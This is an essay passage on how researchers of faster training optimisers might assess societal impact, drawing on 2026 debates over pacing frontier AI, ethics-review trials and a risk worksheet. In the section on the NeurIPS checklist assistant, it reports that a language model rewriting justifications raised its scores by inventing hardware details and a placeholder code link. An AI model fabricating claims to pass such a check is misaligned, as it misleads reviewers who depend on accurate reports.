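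Defenders can also benefit from a better optimiser. A bank can use it to update its fraud detector, and if training time is the main limit on both sides, attackers and defenders may gain about equally. But attackers can train a system to evade detection, and detection may not be practical even when it works. Shevlane and Dafoe note that screening telephone calls for artificial voices could require surveillance and a lot of computation, and could produce many false alarms. Faster training does not solve the legal or social problems. It will therefore tend to help harmful uses more than defences where attackers need a better model and defenders need people to change their behaviour.

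Work on differential technology development turns this difference into advice about what to research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which favours advancing technologies that make other technologies safer, defend against them or offer less risky substitutes. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so it can apply even when nobody could permanently prevent a dangerous one.

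A generic optimiser does not fit easily into this scheme because it speeds up both dangerous and protective technologies. A researcher could choose a problem that matters more to defenders, such as retraining a fraud detector every night on a few new cases. But the same method might also help a criminal who retrains a voice model every night to get past the detector.

Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and release them alongside their results. For an optimiser, this might mean publishing carefully tuned settings for detecting forged images but not for generating them. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers treat openness as a continuum and consider options such as giving access only to trusted users. Neither measure can do much to prevent misuse of an update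 rule that fits on one line. A forger could search for the missing settings, which would take only time and computing.

### Whether speed itself is a risk

So far, faster training has mattered in these arguments only because of the uses it makes cheaper. In 2026, many senior people at AI companies argued that the speed of progress is itself dangerous. That view is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS example, in which authors need not mention faster training because it is too remote from harm.

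In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures in one version. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories thus treat the argument that someone else would do it as a problem to solve rather than as an excuse.

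Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that a slower pace would give researchers time to make the systems safe. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

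Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines possible legislation, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. It rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. One proposed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

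Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect of these waits using a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

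A good optimiser may speed up progress by a similar amount. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, a speed-up by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 is equivalent to between three weeks and two and a half months of growth in computing. The comparison is rough, because a month of computing growth is not the same as a month of progress towards superintelligence, and the leading companies would have to adopt the optimiser. But if a delay of 37 days is worth a company's effort, an advance of several weeks is probably large enough to mention.

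NeurIPS could reply that its example concerns deepfakes and a duty on individual authors, whereas Amodei wants rules for a few very large companies. Both positions can be right. A convergence proof tested on small problems has no visible effect on frontier models. But the exemption for generic algorithms is poorly suited to concerns about the pace of AI progress. The most general optimisers qualify for it most clearly, and they can also speed up the field most because they work on all kinds of models, including the largest language models.

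Slower methods would also delay benefits. Amodei acknowledges this, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the units of the earlier example, postponing a net gain of 4 a year by 126 days loses about 1.4. The delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of a disaster with a harm of 140 by more than one percentage point. Nobody has measured the loss from delay or the reduction in risk. If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei also believes, the loss would be far greater than 1.4, and only a much larger reduction in risk could justify the delay.

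Withholding better optimisers would be a particularly crude way to slow frontier AI development, because it would hold back hospitals as much as the largest AI company. A waiting period applies only to the companies whose speed is the concern. Someone can therefore accept the case for slowing frontier development and still want researchers to publish faster optimisers, while expecting them to report how much these methods speed up the training of large models.

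People who want a slower pace also disagree about who should set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving that decision to an industry that profits from winning the race, and points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei made the September proposal. Karpf adds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. If so, what "someone else" would do depends partly on the rules, and an author cannot treat it as fixed.

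Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI's capabilities set the pace of social change. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they warn that protecting the status quo for its own sake blocks real improvements, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient to misuse.

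On this view, the benefits an author hopes for from a faster optimiser and the harms its critics fear will both be smaller than expected, at least until institutions adapt, but they may not shrink equally. A hospital must get approval for its tumour detector, train its staff and persuade its doctors, while a forger needs no approval. Forgers also face delays, such as finding victims and moving money, but where these are shorter than the hospital's, forgers will make use of the faster optimiser first. Quicker approval for the hospital would then improve the balance of benefit and harm more than a slower optimiser, which would delay both the hospital and the forgers.

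## Other ways of assessing impact and what trials of them found

A statement written just before a deadline may not be the best way to assess an optimiser's effects. Since NeurIPS introduced its requirement for impact statements, people have suggested reviewing projects before they begin, checking authors' answers with a language model, citing other people's critical work, filling in a risk sheet and keeping dangerous results private. Only the first two have had trials that reported results. Both trials mainly measured whether participants liked the process. They provide a little evidence that it changed the research and none that it reduced harm.

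### Why statements may fail

Prunkl and colleagues predicted many of the problems in early 2021. Foreseeing the effects of a technique with many uses is hard, and computer scientists rarely have any training in it. They had no accepted model of a good statement, and NeurIPS had not said precisely whether it wanted authors to reflect, to inform policymakers or to expose unethical work. Writing the statement took time away from the paper, which mattered much more to reviewers. Employers, especially companies, might also prefer their researchers not to publicise risks.

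They added that a statement that overstates benefits or omits risks can be worse than none, because it gives readers a false sense of security. An example is a statement that promises a faster optimiser will save energy but doesn't mention the rebound effect.

They recommended greater transparency, better guidance, stronger incentives and public debate. They wanted conferences to explain the purpose of the requirement and how reviewers would judge the statements, publish examples, offer prizes, bring in outside experts and collect data on whether these measures worked. They also warned that very prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate. ICML later provided standard wording for the statements.

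Most of these remedies would make authors more willing or better prepared to assess impact, but offering a prize does not give an author the knowledge of how demand for training responds to its price. Involving outside experts is more promising. In the British exercise where nanoscientists listed the risks of their projects, the few who dealt with larger impacts had involved specialists from other disciplines.

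### Reviewing a project before it begins

Stanford University has tried asking about risks before the research starts. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who had applied to a Stanford AI institute for a grant could not receive the money until they had completed the review, which had four steps:

1. Applicants submitted a statement with their proposal, usually about a page long. They described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explained how their project's design would reduce them.
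2. The institute judged the proposals on merit and passed on those it wanted to fund.
3. At least two members of a panel read each proposal, rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The panel included computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and historians, and it met to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. The panel either recommended funding straight away or asked the researchers to respond. It could recommend against funding, but only as a last resort.

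The organisers added the part about design because early applicants had tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

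In one proposal for tutoring software, the panel noticed that software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged might score best by concentrating on those most likely to stay and neglecting those at risk of dropping out. The fault would lie in the score, and a better optimiser would only maximise it more effectively. The applicants replied that solving this problem was one of the project's goals, and promised to work with experts on fairness in education.

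Applicants with another proposal, on interpreting remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use their models for surveillance. They considered the added risk minor because such governments could already collect the data to build their own models. Papers on optimisers often make a similar argument, that the work enables nothing new. Panel members objected that the applicants' argument depended on an untested assumption about what malicious users would prefer, and suggested collecting data on how people in each area were already watched. The argument succeeded anyway because the panel did not require a response.

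Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, but 37 per cent of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change. One of them was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy, and another had changed how the project worked with local experts. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to have an influence. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments might have led to one if the data had not already been collected by the time of the review, which took place at the funding stage.

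This is evidence that research changed, but it comes from a few people describing their own projects, all of which the panel had approved. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what participants thought beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The organisers planned to ask for updates in annual grant reports, which could show whether researchers kept their promises.

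This type of review could improve a paper on an optimiser, because the researchers would still have time to plan their measurements. A panel could ask them to record electricity use as well as training time, or to test whether the saving shrinks on larger models. On the Stanford form, applicants also had to consider what happens when other people build on their work, and most of an optimiser's effects come about that way.

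Reducing the risk through design is much harder for an update rule. The panel's influence also depends on grant money, but researchers can often develop an optimiser on small networks without a special grant, and companies pay for their own work. The panel also did not necessarily help with the central question for a general method. One medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide "whether the positives outweigh the negatives".

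### A language model that checks the answers

In 2024, NeurIPS tried a form of help that required far fewer resources, described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors could choose to send a draft to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model received the authors' answer and justification, the official guidelines and the text of the paper. It then wrote comments and marked the answer as raising no significant concerns or needing improvement. Reviewers did not see the results.

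The organisers received 234 submissions, including some repeats. Sixty-three authors completed surveys before and after using the assistant. About 70 per cent of them found it useful, and the same proportion said they would revise their paper or checklist. They had expected more from it.

Fifty-two survey responses described problems, most often inaccuracy (20) or excessive strictness (14). The model treated one paper as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability". Two authors thought the model was bad at handling mathematical papers, and many papers on optimisers are mathematical. Every author received suggestions to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, which made it hard to see which comments mattered.

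In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice, so the organisers could compare the two checklists. The authors changed at least one answer in 22 of these cases, though in one of them they only filled in a blank form. Three changed their answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "Yes", but they may have added a thoughtful discussion or merely pointed to an existing sentence. More than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length.

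Longer justifications are weak evidence of better papers. The organisers showed this by having a second model rewrite the justifications over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback, while the papers stayed unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewrites included invented details of computer hardware and a placeholder web address for code that was supposedly available.

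An automatically written paragraph on the harms of cheaper training would be harder for a reviewer to catch than a web address that leads nowhere, because it could be true of any optimiser even if the authors hadn't thought about it. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the assistant's error rate is out of date, but newer models can also write more convincing justifications.

Such an assistant could still detect within seconds that an answer contradicts its own justification, as the "N/A" for the optimiser AMUSE did. But it would check the answer against NeurIPS's guidelines, so it would have no basis for requesting more than NeurIPS does.

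### Approval and changed research

The two trials are easier to interpret beside the study of ethics flags at ICLR, in which Nishi and colleagues compared papers before and after resubmission:

| Process | What participants thought | What changed | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society Review | All would take part again | 4 of 16 interviewees named a change to their project | Not measured |
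| Checklist assistant | About 70% found it useful | 22 of 40 resubmitted checklists had a different answer | Not measured |
| Ethics flags at ICLR | Three authors interviewed | 76 of 446 papers had relevant changes to methods or procedures | Not measured |

The figures in the third column are not comparable, because changing a checklist answer takes a minute and changing a method can take months. The ICLR figure is the most informative, since it comes from the papers themselves. Approval is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence, as even the interns who praised the industry template were much less willing to use it again.

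The authors Nishi and colleagues interviewed saw review mainly as a test of presentation, and one called it an "editorial process". Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an ethics review before authors can submit a full paper, while they can still change their experiments. They also want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they resubmit, so that new reviewers do not miss unresolved problems. Disclosure would do little for papers on optimisers, because they give reviewers little reason to raise a flag.

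For a general method, counting changes to the research may also be the wrong measure. If no redesign would prevent the bad uses while keeping the good ones, an author can usually contribute only information, such as how much computation the method saves and on which tasks. A trial could give policymakers or other researchers two versions of a paper and test whether one helped them predict the method's effects better, but none of these studies did this.

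### Citing people who have studied the harm

Jessica Hullman suggested a simpler reform in 2024, in which authors would "address potential impacts in the context of their discussion of related work" and cite relevant critical research, instead of writing a statement from their own knowledge and impressions. A paper on an optimiser, which already compares its method with others such as Adam, might also cite a study of the rebound effect and compare its own saving with those in the study.

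Hullman gave four reasons:

- Critics have less incentive than authors to write as little as possible about harm.
- Authors do not know how reviewers judge impact statements, but they do know what to expect if they leave out a relevant citation.
- Few machine-learning researchers are experts on social effects, so they should start from the work of people who are and add only what is missing.
- Authors often write about related work early, so they might notice a problem in time to act on it. Hullman was less confident of this.

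One reader replied that the proposal would lead to "citation manufacturing". As the deadline approached, authors would look for any critical paper to cite and copy each other's references, while critics would race to publish the standard complaint about each technique. Papers would then keep citing an early, mistaken critique while better ones went unread. The reader considered this worse than an empty statement, which only wastes time. Another reader thought that such requirements rarely affect people with bad intentions and mostly burden those who would never have done dangerous research.

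Hullman answered that the post was not a defence of impact statements, that the statements would probably remain, and that low-risk papers could presumably still omit the subject.

Copying references is less of a problem for optimisers than for most research, because many papers could cite the same good study of cheaper training. But unless authors added their own figures, they would still be writing a template sentence, only with a reference.

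The first critic also doubted that impact statements had ever achieved anything, and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them, then checking a year later whether the two groups' impacts differed. Random assignment would be much better than surveys. But an update rule has the same uses with or without a statement, so it would be better to check whether researchers had measured energy use or changed their plans for the next project. If 10 per cent did so without the requirement and 15 per cent with it, the trial would need about 700 papers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. NeurIPS as a whole has enough papers for this, but optimisation had only 125 in 2020.

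Comparing Hullman's own proposal with a separate statement would be just as easy. Hullman suggested measuring which was easier to write and which gave better results, but no one appears to have run this test.

### A sheet that counts generality as a risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) to get researchers to consider existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. It includes a sheet of 15 questions for papers on AI safety. The first eight cover how the work makes advanced AI safer, and the next six cover whether it improves safety more than general capabilities, meaning how well models perform typical tasks. The last is for doubts and clarifications.

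They were concerned that safety researchers might accidentally speed up dangerous technology. Question 12 therefore has a box to tick if the work advances any of a long list of general goals, including "efficiency", "scalability" and "optimization". The generality that exempts an optimiser at NeurIPS is a reason to tick this box.

An honest author of an optimiser that cuts the cost of training language models might complete the main questions like this:

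| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How is the work intended to reduce existential risk? | It isn't. |
| 3. Does it reduce risk indirectly? | Perhaps, by making safety training cheaper. |
| 5. Are the findings fragile, for example because they depend heavily on hyperparameters? | Tick, unless careful tuning of every method gives the same result. |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | There is no evidence that it does. |
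| 10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | A company could train a stronger model with the same computing. |
| 11. Does it advance ordinary capabilities research? | Tick. |
| 12. Does it advance general goals such as efficiency? | Tick. |
| 15. What else is uncertain? | Whether the saving lasts on larger models, and who will adopt the method. |

Question 10 is the most useful here. It requires the author to describe one way the work could do harm, and for an optimiser the answer follows directly from the main result. The question is much more relevant to the dispute over the pace of AI progress than NeurIPS's deepfake example.

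Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the idea that researchers must show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, including competition and pressure to work quickly. They were defending safety research with diffuse benefits, but their argument applies equally to diffuse harms, and so counts against the direct-path rule.

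Authors can still find reasons not to tick a box. In the completed example for a paper on moral behaviour in text-based games, the researchers had altered a software library so that a language model could generate text more efficiently. They acknowledged under question 10 that this contributed to capabilities, but left question 12 blank because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools offered similar speed-ups. That is reasonable for a by-product. Researchers proposing an optimiser could not call the speed-up minor, though they could easily point to rival methods.

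The tick boxes also do not distinguish an optimiser that saves 2 per cent from one that saves 30. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice that researchers measure their effect on both safety and general performance would help. Adversarial training, for instance, makes a network more robust by training it on deliberately misleading inputs, but it costs much more than ordinary training. Suppose ordinary training costs $100,000 and adversarial training $300,000. An optimiser that cut both by 30 per cent would leave adversarial training three times as expensive, but would reduce the extra cost from $200,000 to $140,000, and a few more companies might decide to pay it. If it cut only the cost of adversarial training, the case that it favoured safety would be much stronger.

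The sheet leaves out most issues that matter to other users of an optimiser, such as fraud, medicine and energy. A tick does not mean that a paper is harmful, because Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater capabilities have mixed effects on safety. They provide five completed sheets as examples but no trial, so nobody knows whether the questions would change what researchers do.

### Keeping a result private

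A written warning does not help when publishing a finding is itself dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

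OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026), and have not named the affected algorithms, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports disclosing weaknesses carefully, so that defenders have time to act, but opposes slowing the search for them. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that people learn which cryptographic systems to trust by trying to break them.

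Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on the digital signature scheme HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them posed no immediate danger.

Keeping the December findings secret makes sense because it gives the people who run the affected systems time to switch to the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once everyone else has switched too, publishing the details will do much less harm. Until then, secrecy does the public little harm, since the main benefit of knowing about a weakness is being able to remove it, and operators can do that without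 seeing the attack.

None of this applies to an optimiser that speeds up all training. There is no particular system to repair and no operator to warn. After a year's delay, a forger could use the method just as well, and hospitals would have gone without it in the meantime. A company that withheld an optimiser but used it internally would also gain an advantage over its competitors without slowing its own work.

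Even where secrecy makes sense, it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the danger is. The Rupture Brief reports that three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the agency's own notice that day described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Readers cannot judge the threat for themselves without knowing which algorithms are involved. It is also too early to tell whether the restrictions have prevented any attacks.

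Researchers who develop a general method can still use this approach for part of a paper. Suppose a group tests a black-box optimiser by searching for signals that make a particular insulin pump fail, and finds some. The group could publish the optimiser, report the signals to the manufacturer and withhold them from the public until patients have safer pumps. This would protect the patients, but the group would still need to explain in the paper what else a better search method makes easier.
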